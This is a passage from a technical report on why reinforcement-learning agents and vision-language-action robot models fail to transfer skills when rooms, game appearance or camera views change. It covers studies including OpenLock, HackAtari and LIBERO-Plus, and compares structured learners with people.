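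The training did little to make the agents learn anything more general. They trained on only six of the 105 different CC3 rooms that seven positions allow (35 ways to place three grey levers, times three choices of which one comes first). The 16-bit input also identified each lever by its place in the list, and a standard network has separate weights for each place. A network that learns what to do after the second lever moves therefore doesn't automatically apply that lesson to the fifth. It would have to learn the correspondence from examples, and six rooms provide very few.

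This setup also limits what the study can show about appearance. The agents had no images to interpret, and grey always meant the same thing. OpenLock tested whether they could cope with new role assignments and an additional lever. It did not test whether they could recognize a familiar mechanism in unfamiliar colours or from another angle.

### Why earlier training did harm

The lack of an abstract representation would explain why three-lever training didn't help, but not, by itself, why it hurt. A network that had learned nothing reusable about locks might be expected to start over and score about the same as one trained from scratch, particularly after 200 passes through the new rooms. TRPO ended up a hundred times worse in CC4, so something must have stopped it from learning rooms that an untrained network could learn.

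The agent may have lost its tendency to explore. A new policy-gradient agent tries many actions because their probabilities start out similar. As training succeeds, the probabilities of the successful actions rise towards one. Suppose an agent has learned to push the left lever first with 99.9% probability, and it enters a room where that lever is locked. Pushing the lever changes nothing, so the agent sees the same input and pushes again until the attempt ends. It would take 1,000 attempts on average to start with a different lever, more than the 700 allowed. Because nearly all its attempts are identical and unrewarded, the agent also gets almost no evidence that another action would be better.

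TRPO's scores look a lot like this. After three-lever training, it averaged exactly 700.00 under five of the six rewards in CC4 and five of the six in CE4, so it finished none of the rooms behind those averages. By calculation, an agent pressing buttons at random would finish a four-lever room within 700 attempts about 0.7% of the time, or in about two of the 300 rooms behind each average. TRPO did worse than that, which suggests a policy stuck on a few actions. Agents trained from scratch also failed under some of these rewards. But under one that gave a larger reward for each new solution, TRPO scored 6.43 from scratch and 700.00 after CC3 training.

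It is unclear whether a penalty for pushing immovable levers, which lowers the reward for failed pushes, helps such an agent get unstuck. Adding the penalty to the reward for new solutions improved PPO's scores after transfer in both schemas and A2C's in CE4, but it worsened A2C's scores in CC4 and TRPO's in both.

The other possibility is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes less able to learn from new data. Exploring more would not help in that case, because the network would change little even when trained on useful examples. The 2020 networks used tanh units, whose output levels off near 1 or −1 for large inputs. Near those limits, small changes to a unit's incoming weights barely affect its output, and the learning signal passing through it almost disappears. Large weights can push many units into this range. The researchers penalized large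 weights, which works against the problem but doesn't rule it out.

Two further experiments could tell these explanations apart. The first would force a transferred agent to act randomly for a while in the new rooms. If that restored its learning, the problem was exploration. The second would train a freshly initialized network on the examples collected this way. If that network learned from them and the transferred agent still couldn't, the problem was plasticity. The OpenLock papers report neither experiment, so the cause of the collapse remains unknown.

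Exploration is a less convincing explanation for the 2018 failures. Edmonds and colleagues raised the share of random actions back to 50% after every room so that the agent would not keep using its policy from the previous one. They also tried reducing exploration as quickly as people's attempts fell during training, but the agent then settled on a meaningless policy almost immediately because it had made too few discoveries to learn from.

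### How much of the conclusion survives

Edmonds and colleagues' best reply is that the agents performed worse in transfer, while people performed better, even though the agents had very favorable conditions. An agent could make up to 700,000 attempts in the four-lever rooms, while people in the transfer conditions had 30. The agents also received the exact state of the room and did not have to interpret a picture or control an arm.

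In 2018, Edmonds and colleagues recognized that an optimal policy for OpenLock has to remember earlier solutions, and they tried adding the number of solutions found so far to the agent's input. It made no difference to performance. This partly answers the argument about memory, because the count should have helped at least a little if memory had been the only obstacle.

But the number of solutions found is a poor substitute for memory. An agent that has found one solution can't tell from the number which one it was, and the number leaves out every failed push. Until the agent finds its first solution, the number stays at zero and doesn't help it keep track of the levers it has tested. This DDQN was also getting worse in rooms it had visited repeatedly, so removing one obstacle may have made no difference because others remained. The researchers suggested recurrent networks, which carry information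 from one step to the next, as a better test.

Lack of memory can't explain all of the failure. An agent without memory could still have used the colours alone to finish an unfamiliar four-lever room in 22 attempts on average. Most of the 2020 agents didn't retain even this use of the colours after training in three-lever rooms with the same colours and the same number of actions. TRPO took 658 attempts, which is a failure to transfer whatever the cause.

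The claim that these model-free methods lacked necessary mechanisms is therefore correct in a broad sense, because memory is one such mechanism. It is much less clear that they lacked a special capacity for causal abstraction. The structured agent that Edmonds and colleagues built, which did transfer in some conditions, doesn't settle this. They gave it causal schemas, but they also had it discard every sequence of actions that produced no effect. Its advantage over the neural networks may therefore have come from remembering its failures as well as from its schemas.

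## How do learners with built-in structure transfer?

Researchers who doubt that ordinary training produces abstract representations have tried building some of the structure into their systems. Some systems are given a list of possible mechanisms, while others have to learn the mechanism but are built to store it separately from how the environment looks.

### An agent with a list of locks

The agent that Edmonds and colleagues designed for OpenLock combines two kinds of knowledge, one of which is a set of running counts. Whenever the agent acts, it records whether anything changed, with separate counts for the lever's colour, the lever's position and the type of action. It estimates how likely an action is to change something by multiplying the three probabilities from these counts. Because the agent treats colour and position as independent, what it learns about one grey lever applies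 to grey levers in any position. The neural networks in the same study had to learn this again for each place in their input. The agent keeps long-term counts across rooms and starts each new room with a scaled-down copy, so that a few observations can shift its estimates.

The other kind of knowledge is a hierarchy of beliefs about the lock:

- An atomic schema is a general pattern: a simple chain, common cause or common effect.
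- An abstract schema fits such a pattern to the present task, with three actions per attempt and the right number of solutions, but names no levers.
- An instantiated schema assigns particular levers to the roles.
- A causal chain is a single attempt, such as top, left, door.

After each room, the agent updates its belief in the atomic schemas according to how closely each resembles the room's solutions. In a new room, belief passes down the hierarchy. The supplement by Edmonds and colleagues gives the weight that an atomic schema lends to each abstract schema as

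exp(−D)/Z

where D is the graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one diagram into the other, and Z is the sum of exp(−D) over all the abstract schemas. Each abstract schema divides its belief equally among the instantiated schemas that match it and contain every solution found so far. These divide theirs equally among their chains. If a sequence of actions has no effect, the agent deletes every chain that contains it, along with every instantiated schema that contains one of those chains.

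To choose an action, the agent multiplies the two kinds of knowledge:

belief in a step ∝ (chance that it changes something, from the counts) × (belief in it, from the schemas)

It considers only actions that belong to some chain ending with an open door. For each one, it adds up this product over the possible outcomes, then picks the action with the highest total.

### One room, step by step

Suppose the agent has trained on common-effect rooms and enters the CE4 room described earlier, where any of the top, lower-left and bottom levers unlocks the left one. The numbers below are illustrative, calculated from the agent's rules. The agent has learned from its counts to ignore white levers and pulling, and it gives common effect a probability of 0.8 and common cause 0.2. Each four-lever schema is two edits from its own atomic schema and four from the other. The weights are exp(−2)/(exp(−2)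 + exp(−4)) = 0.88 and 0.12, so the belief in CE4 is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73. Even an agent certain of common effect would start with a belief in CE4 of only 0.88, because the weighting always leaves some probability for the other schema.

| Possible lock | On entering | After the left lever fails to move | After top, left, door works |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common effect, left lever last | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
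| Common effect, another lever last | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause, left lever first | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause, top lever first | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Common cause, lower-left or bottom lever first | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0 |

At the start, all 12 pairs of grey levers are equally likely to open the door, whatever the agent believes about the schema. Suppose the agent pushes the left lever and it doesn't move. That rules out every chain starting with the left lever, which eliminates four of the eight possible locks. The best remaining plan is to push one of the other levers and then the left one. The agent pushes the top lever, then the left lever, then the door, and the door opens.

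An agent trained on common cause would have made the same choices up to this point. The agent trained on common effect now keeps the left lever in second place and tries a new first lever, which works. The agent trained on common cause instead keeps the top lever first and tries a new second lever, which wastes an attempt but eliminates the last common-cause lock.

The table also shows that the agent is not fully Bayesian. A locked first lever is three times as likely in a common-cause room as in a common-effect room, so an ideal reasoner would have cut its belief in common effect from 0.73 to 0.47 after the first push. The agent redistributes belief within each schema during a room, but revises its belief in the atomic schemas only afterwards.

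### What the agent achieved

Edmonds and colleagues tested 40 agents in each condition using the same procedure as for humans, in which each agent visited each room once and had 30 attempts there. In CE4 rooms, agents trained on common effect did significantly better than agents trained on common cause (t(79) = 3.0, p = .004). In CC4 rooms, the training schema made no significant difference (t(79) = 0.63). They report p = .44, but that t value implies about .53.

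The agent benefited from the matching schema in only one kind of room, while people benefited in both. Edmonds and colleagues therefore overstate the match when they describe its results as qualitatively and quantitatively similar to people's. Still, the agent learned from one visit per room, which the reinforcement-learning agents could not do.

The researchers also disabled each half of the agent's knowledge in turn. Without the schemas, the agent followed similar trends but did worse, and the training schema no longer made a significant difference in CC4 (p = .42) or CE4 (p = .43). This is good evidence that the benefit in CE4 came from the schemas. But the weakened agent could still learn which levers tend to move, and nothing in the description suggests that it stopped deleting failed sequences. Its similar trends suggest that these simpler abilities account for a good part of the full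 agent's advantage over the neural networks.

Without the counts, the agent had to try many versions of the right schema on levers that never move. Surprisingly, training on common cause helped this agent most, even in CE4 rooms. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the wrong schema may have helped it find a first solution sooner, which would have narrowed the search for the others, but they leave this for future work.

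The designers gave the agent a list of possible schemas that included both schemas used in the test. They also built in the number of solutions and the assumption that the same actions always have the same effects. The agent had to work out which schema applied and which lever had which role. The test therefore shows how a learner can use a schema, but not how it could invent one. The researchers acknowledge that listing every hypothesis soon becomes impractical. Counting only pushes, a four-lever common-cause lock can fit into a seven-lever room in 140 ways and into a 20-lever room in 19,380 ways.

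### Keeping the transitions and relearning the labels

A system can instead learn the mechanism from experience and keep it when the appearance changes. Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues (2023) did this in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*. Their model has a transition table, which gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another after each action, and a separate emission table, which links each hidden state to an observation. These correspond to the hidden rule P and the rendering rule q of a block MDP. The model learns the transitions in the first environment, then freezes them in the next and learns only the new links to observations.

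For example, two rings might each have four places and the actions "next" and "back". In the first ring, the learner sees a motorbike, a book, a table and a chair, and then the motorbike again. In the second, it starts at a cup and takes "next" three times, seeing a lamp, a shoe and a key.

| Hidden state | "Next" leads to | "Back" leads to | First ring | Second ring |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | motorbike | cup |
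| 2 | 3 | 1 | book | lamp |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | table | shoe |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | chair | key |

The learner keeps the two middle columns and fills in the last one. It can now predict that "next" leads from the key to the cup, and "back" from the cup to the key, though it has tried neither. It has experienced three of the eight transitions and can infer the other five, whereas a learner without the table would have to try all eight.

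If a second, identical cup replaces the shoe, seeing a cup is no longer enough to tell whether "next" leads to the lamp or the key, but a cup reached from the lamp by "next" must be state 3. Guntupalli and colleagues' model lets several hidden states, called clones, share an observation, and uses the preceding steps to tell them apart. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) illustrates the benefit of clones with a task in which an agent visits goals in the order A, B, C, B. At B, the agent must know which visit it is on to decide where to go next. A version of the agent with clones needed fewer steps and earned more reward than versions without them.

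A learner with several stored tables also has to choose among them. If it also knew a four-place corridor in which "next" has no effect at the far end, a fourth "next" in the second ring would distinguish the two tables, because the ring table predicts the cup and the corridor table predicts the key again. Guntupalli and colleagues fit new labels to each stored table and choose the table that makes the observations most probable.

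They tested this in six simulated three-dimensional rooms with different layouts, changing the lighting and the colours of the walls and floor. During a random walk, the model identified the right layout in all six rooms within 2,000 steps, whereas learning a room from scratch took about 50,000. Choosing among six known layouts is much easier than learning a new one, so the comparison measures the benefit of already having the right schema.

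In another task, an agent using graph schemas had to reach goals on a four-by-four grid whose symbols changed places every episode. It learned the grid in nine episodes and then took the shortest possible routes. A neural network called an episodic planning network needed more than 10 million episodes to reach its best performance. But this difference exaggerates the advantage of graph schemas, because the network had to learn how to explore as well as how the grid worked, while the researchers had programmed how their agent explored. The agent earned 26.4 rewards per episode with an efficient exploration route, comparable to the network, but only 17.3 with random exploration.

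Frozen transitions suit changes in appearance, but not OpenLock's changes in the levers' roles. The transition table identifies actions by name, so an action such as "next" must mean the same thing in both environments. In the rewired two-lever room, pushing the left lever first now does nothing, while pushing the right one first works. To reuse the table, the learner would have to relabel the actions as well as the pictures.

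### A neural network with separate parts

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine makes a similar separation inside a neural network that learns by gradient descent. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, brain regions that help animals navigate and remember.

The network has two sets of weights that learn at different speeds. The slow weights, trained across many environments, update an abstract code for the learner's location after each action. The fast weights store what the learner has seen at each location and are reset in each new environment. In the ring, the slow weights would encode that four steps of "next" lead back to the start, and the fast weights would store where the cup, lamp, shoe and key are.

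The network receives only observations and actions, and learns by predicting the next observation. To predict well, it has to give each location its own code, so that memories of different locations don't get mixed up, and it has to produce the same code for a location whichever route leads there. In a family tree, for instance, "uncle" has to change the code in the same way as "father" followed by "brother".

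After training on many family trees, the network could learn that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, and infer that Fran is Bob's niece. After training on ordered lists, it could be given a new sequence from A down to E and infer that B is three places above E. It had not been given these answers in the new environments, so it must have carried over something about the structure.

Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that they made "critical choices" in the network's architecture, including separating structure from content. But the network learned the structure itself. Of the systems described here, it comes closest to showing that a neural network can learn an abstract representation in the sense used in this report.

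### From Breakout to Pong

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against bricks. In Pong, the paddle usually moves up and down, and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent. The games share a basic skill, but *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (2018) points out that their images, actions, transitions and rewards differ. No one-to-one renaming turns one game into the other, so a learner can carry over only part of what it has learned about how the first game works.

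Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, built a model that managed this. DORA, short for Discovery of Relations by Analogy, is an unconventional neural network that compares objects and learns units for relations such as "above" and "right of". It keeps track of which object has which role by the timing of its units. For example, it represents the ball as being to the right of the paddle by firing the unit for "further right" just before the unit for the ball, and the unit for "further left" just before the unit for the paddle.

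DORA first learned relations from the screens of 250 games of random play. It then played 1,000 games of Breakout to learn which action to take in each situation, such as moving right when the ball was to the right. It matched moving up in Pong with moving right in Breakout, and inferred that it should move up when the ball was above the paddle. It played Pong well from its first game. Four comparison networks learned Breakout but scored zero on Pong.

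A preprocessor divided the screen into objects and gave DORA each one's position, size and colour. This can't fully explain the result, because three of the comparison networks received the same input. But the researchers also assumed that DORA had already identified the relations that mattered: whether the ball was left of, right of or level with the paddle, and how it had moved sideways since the previous moment. With three relative positions, three kinds of movement and three actions, DORA had to learn a table of only 27 values. The comparison networks had to learn what to ignore without this help.

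When the researchers disrupted DORA's timing after it had learned Breakout, it failed to transfer to Pong, so transfer in this model depended on tracking which object played which part. The test doesn't show that other networks need the same mechanism, or that DORA could have found the relevant relations itself. Doumas and colleagues say they have no complete solution for choosing among many relations. A follow-up, *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), addresses this problem with a model that learns relational rules from rewards in Breakout, Pong and a third game, Demon Attack, with a growing number of candidate relations.

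### Does building in structure answer the question?

Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018) argue in *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* that structured models usually generalize better than deep networks but need their designers to specify the crucial representations in advance. They present DORA as a model that avoids this requirement, because it starts with general abilities to compare things and respond to timing, and learns particular relations from experience.

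The best argument for building in structure is that every learner starts with some assumptions, and good ones can apply very widely. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine used the same separation of structure and content for family trees, ordered lists and spatial maps. Building in structure also lets researchers remove one part at a time and see whether transfer disappears, as they did with DORA's timing and the OpenLock agent's schemas. Finding out why an ordinary network fails is much harder.

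Critics can reply that designers often supply what the learner was supposed to find. Edmonds and colleagues supplied the schemas, Doumas and colleagues chose the relevant relations, and Guntupalli and colleagues trained their model on one layout at a time, so it never had to work out which experiences belonged together. Doumas and colleagues write that for relations such as chasing and loving, "the hard part is finding the invariants", meaning the features that all instances share. Built-in assumptions can also fail badly when they are wrong. If a lever in OpenLock jammed once, the theory-based agent would delete the correct lock from its list and have no way to restore it within that room.

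This objection is convincing against the theory-based agent as an account of where abstractions come from, but it is much weaker against the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which learned its transition structure by gradient descent. It is still unclear whether that network needed its special architecture or only practice in many environments with a common structure. One way to find out would be to train a standard network with memory on the same environments and test whether it could also predict transitions it had never seen.

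## What happens to agents trained on pixels when the picture changes?

The OpenLock agents received a list of lever states, so they never had to recognize a lever in a picture. Agents that play video games or control robots from camera images must both find the objects and learn what to do with them. A change in the picture can interfere with either task.

### Breakout with the parts moved

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Breakout and tested them on rearranged versions of the game without further training. The colours and the local rules, such as how a ball bounces off a paddle, stayed the same. But no one-to-one renaming turns Breakout into, say, a game with three balls, so an agent could do well only by reusing the local rules in a new layout.

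One of the agents was A3C, a close relative of the A2C agent from the OpenLock study. The other, the Schema Network, received a list of the object parts on the screen instead of an image, with each part already labelled as belonging to a brick, the ball, a wall or the paddle. From this list it learned rules of the form "if these parts are next to each other, and the agent takes this action, then that will be true a moment later". Kansky and colleagues call each rule a schema. Like an OpenLock schema, it refers to no particular object, so it applies wherever the objects are, but it covers much less. The Schema Network chooses its actions by working backward from a possible reward.

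| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that reappears in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on standard Breakout, so raising the paddle or adding a wall hardly affected it. The paper doesn't report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much these changes lowered its score. A3C also trained for only 200,000 frames, while Atari agents now commonly train for 200 million, so it may not have played well even before the changes.

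Object labels helped A3C with the raised paddle and the three balls, but not with the other two changes. The labels therefore explain only part of the Schema Network's lead, and its rules and planning probably account for much of the rest. But Kansky and colleagues assume that a separate vision system finds and labels the objects, so we can learn little from their results about whether a learner could recognize a ball that had changed colour.

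### Actions tied to the background

An agent can also go wrong by paying attention to the wrong part of the picture. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that connect reward with details that have nothing to do with the mechanism. They describe the picture as

φ(s) = h(f(s), g(s))

where s is the hidden state, f draws whatever looks the same in every level, g draws whatever differs between levels, and h combines the two. The mechanism never changes. Observational overfitting occurs when the agent's actions depend on g.

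For example, suppose a paddle has to move a distance s to meet a falling ball. The picture shows the ball's distance from the paddle, x = s, and the position of a cloud, y = c × s, where c differs between levels. A very simple network moves the paddle by

k₁x + k₂y = (k₁ + c × k₂)s

In a training level with c = 1, the paddle meets every ball as long as k₁ + k₂ = 1, so a network that relies only on the ball gets the same reward as one that relies only on the cloud. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally and stops when each reaches ½. With these weights, the paddle doesn't move in a new level where the cloud moves the other way (c = −1), and it moves half as far as it should in a level with no cloud.

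Training on both levels would leave only one solution, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. But real pictures contain many background details. With nine clouds that all follow s, the same training would give the ball a tenth of the total weight. In Song and colleagues' simulations of linear control tasks, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions. Making the network deeper or wider narrowed the gap.

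In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, an agent earned reward by moving right through 47 training levels. A map of the pixels that most affected its choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard. When researchers showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still learned to collect the target reward of 5,000 in training. This was possible because the game is deterministic, so the numbers on the scoreboard correspond to how far the character has got.

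Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Both gains are small compared with the gap between a reward of 5,000 in training and about 1,100 in testing, so the scoreboard was a minor part of the problem. The agent may have relied on other background details, such as clouds, or may not have learned to handle new terrain.

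### Altered Atari games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test of trained game-playing agents, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They edited the console's memory while Atari games ran to recolour objects, move them or change how they behave. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations of over 30 games. They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, choosing mostly changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

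The six main agents were DQN, three methods derived from it, PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. All had trained only on the original games, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests. The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The analysis covers 128 people.

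The paper's overall scores combine results from changes that test different things. The table below separates changes in appearance from changes in layout and rules, using the paper's raw scores for three of the agents. Each score is an average that leaves out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the episodes.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Appearance** | | | | |
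| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | – |
| Freeway: all cars turn black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | – |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | – |
| **Layout** | | | | |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
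| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| **Rules** | | | | |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent stops while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

The changes of appearance are the most direct test of whether agents can recognize a familiar mechanism. In Boxing, changing the player's colour reduced all six agents to about the level of random play. In River Raid with new colours, the agents did worse than random play, which scored 1,476. An agent that simply could not interpret the picture might do about as well as random play, so the new colours were probably triggering the wrong actions.

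In Breakout, DQN and PPO played as well as before when the bricks changed colour, but lost nearly all their performance when the paddle and ball changed colour. A good player should watch the ball and paddle, so this isn't observational overfitting. The agents seem to have attended to the right objects but encoded them in a way that depended on how they looked in training. The ball was always the same colour in training, so the agents had no chance to learn that its colour didn't matter.

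The games with new rules are weaker evidence. Freeway with parked cars is easier to play, but its mechanism is different. An agent that understood how cars affect the chicken it controls could have worked out that it should walk straight across. Its failure to do so shows that it had learned a fixed policy and couldn't plan a new one, but not that it had failed to recognize a mechanism it knew. Kangaroo is even harder to interpret. Delfosse and colleagues observe that agents there prefer fighting enemies to rescuing the baby kangaroo, and removing the enemies takes away that source of points.

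As in the paddle-and-cloud example, an agent playing Pong can judge the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it. Delfosse and colleagues had found earlier that agents do rely on the opponent, and most lost badly once it stopped moving. Giving an agent objects instead of pixels doesn't necessarily remove this shortcut. A network that received the objects' positions and types dropped from a score of 19 to −20 when the opponent stopped moving, while an agent built from decision trees over objects scored 16 before and 17 after.

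Agents of this kind also kept their scores when colours changed, as one would expect, because something else had already identified the objects for them.

IMPALA held up best of the six main agents, although it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people played. One reason may be its network, which Song and colleagues found generalized better than the simpler one common in Atari research and was worse at memorizing levels from background details alone. But according to the 2025 paper's main text, only IMPALA had the larger network, while according to an appendix, the PPO agent had a similar one. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain why IMPALA kept a quarter of its Breakout score and PPO kept about 1%.

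The comparison with people is less informative than the paper's title suggests. In Boxing, people played no better than random both before and after the colour change, so they had no skill to lose. They also always played the altered game last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and, unlike the agents, could keep learning during the test. These advantages probably explain some of their improvement. IMPALA lost three-quarters of its Breakout score but still scored seven times as much as people did.

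Even so, the difference in Breakout is hard to dismiss. People's skill was modest but well above chance, and they kept it after a change that removed almost all of PPO's much greater skill.

### People in a game without familiar objects

People cope better with some changes of appearance than with others. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing the rules, the rewards or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

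| How the game looked | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn as something misleading | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
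| All visual clues to the objects removed | 20 | 40 |

Dubey and colleagues ran a learning agent on a smaller version of the game, because the full one was too hard for it. The agent used a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for exploring, and learned each redrawn game from scratch. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference. Learning took nearly twice as long only when platforms no longer looked like other platforms, or ladders like other ladders. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so tends to treat similar patches alike.

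This doesn't make the agent more robust than people, because it had no earlier knowledge that a new picture could make useless. The Atari agents did have such knowledge, and their performance collapsed when the picture changed. People who played Dubey and colleagues' game already knew about keys, ladders and spikes, but they needed the pictures to work out which parts of that knowledge applied. Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks.

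Misleading pictures slowed people down more than uninformative ones. When the enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladders looked like fire, people took 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes when the objects were plain blocks. This resembles negative transfer, since what people already knew made them play worse. In a separate small game, people walked straight to a princess and ended the game without finding several hidden rewards. A player that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

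Human transfer therefore also depends on appearance, though usually not on features as superficial as colour. This fits Gick and Holyoak's finding that people could apply the fortress story to the tumour puzzle but rarely noticed the connection on their own. In both cases, people had useful knowledge but lacked a cue to use it.

Dubey and colleagues did not test whether people who had mastered the original game could play a redrawn one, since each participant played only once. They report anecdotally that they themselves found it extremely hard to finish a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

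People still learned far faster than the agent. They finished a simpler, introductory game in just under a minute, which the paper counts as about 3,000 action inputs. At that rate, 20 minutes in the hardest version is roughly 60,000 inputs, while the agent took 4 million in the simpler game. People could still rely on gravity and the arrow keys working as they expected, and probably also on general habits of exploring and remembering.

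### Robots that see and follow instructions

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. They take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements of a robot arm. They usually build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text, so they have been trained on a far greater variety of objects than an agent that has only played Breakout.

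*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on changed versions of LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. A new camera angle, different lighting or a new background texture changes only the appearance of a task. Moving the objects changes the starting state but not the mechanism. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for five of the models.

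| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Layout | Reworded instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The better models performed fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds. New camera positions lowered performance much more, but calling the changes modest, as Fei and colleagues do, understates them. Some test cameras are twice as far from the scene as the original, and others are moved around it by up to 75 degrees.

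Some of the apparent robustness to camera changes comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the test doesn't move. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time after a camera change, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time. A model can therefore do well by relying on the unchanged view, without recognizing the scene from a new angle.

Newer models have made the most progress on the easier changes, such as lighting and background. Under the benchmark's standard rule, described in *DIVA* (2026), a model may train only on the original LIBERO demonstrations before it is tested on the altered scenes. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% with new lighting and 93.3% with new backgrounds, but 69.7% with new camera positions. The one in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost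 less than two points when the lighting or background changed, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% across all the changes, slightly ahead of the strong π0.5 model. That overall score hides much weaker results for changes in camera position (60.9%) and layout (58.4%).

Layout scores can also be misleadingly high, because the layout test by Fei and colleagues mixes trials that add irrelevant objects with trials that move the object the robot needs. The extra objects hardly affected several models, but those models did much worse when the target moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested moved targets separately. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to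 pick up, the arm still reached for where the bottle had been and closed its gripper on nothing.

Success with reworded instructions can also mislead, because the model may be ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its performance on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so the picture alone is often enough to identify the task. As with the ball and the cloud, two cues, here the picture and the instruction, matched throughout training, so the model could succeed without learning which one mattered.

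All these tests took place in simulation, where researchers can change one thing at a time. In an unfamiliar home, the camera angle, lighting, objects and layout would all change together. When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than expected from its results on each change alone.

Further training can restore some of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, and its success rate with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. When the robot arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the same training raised the success rate only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

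## Which training methods make a skill survive a change of appearance?

The simplest way to protect a skill against a change of appearance is to vary the training, which helped OpenVLA-OFT handle new camera positions. Researchers have also trained networks to encode different pictures in similar ways, given agents a memory so they can work out what has changed, and rewarded models for results instead of giving them answers to copy.

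### Training on many levels

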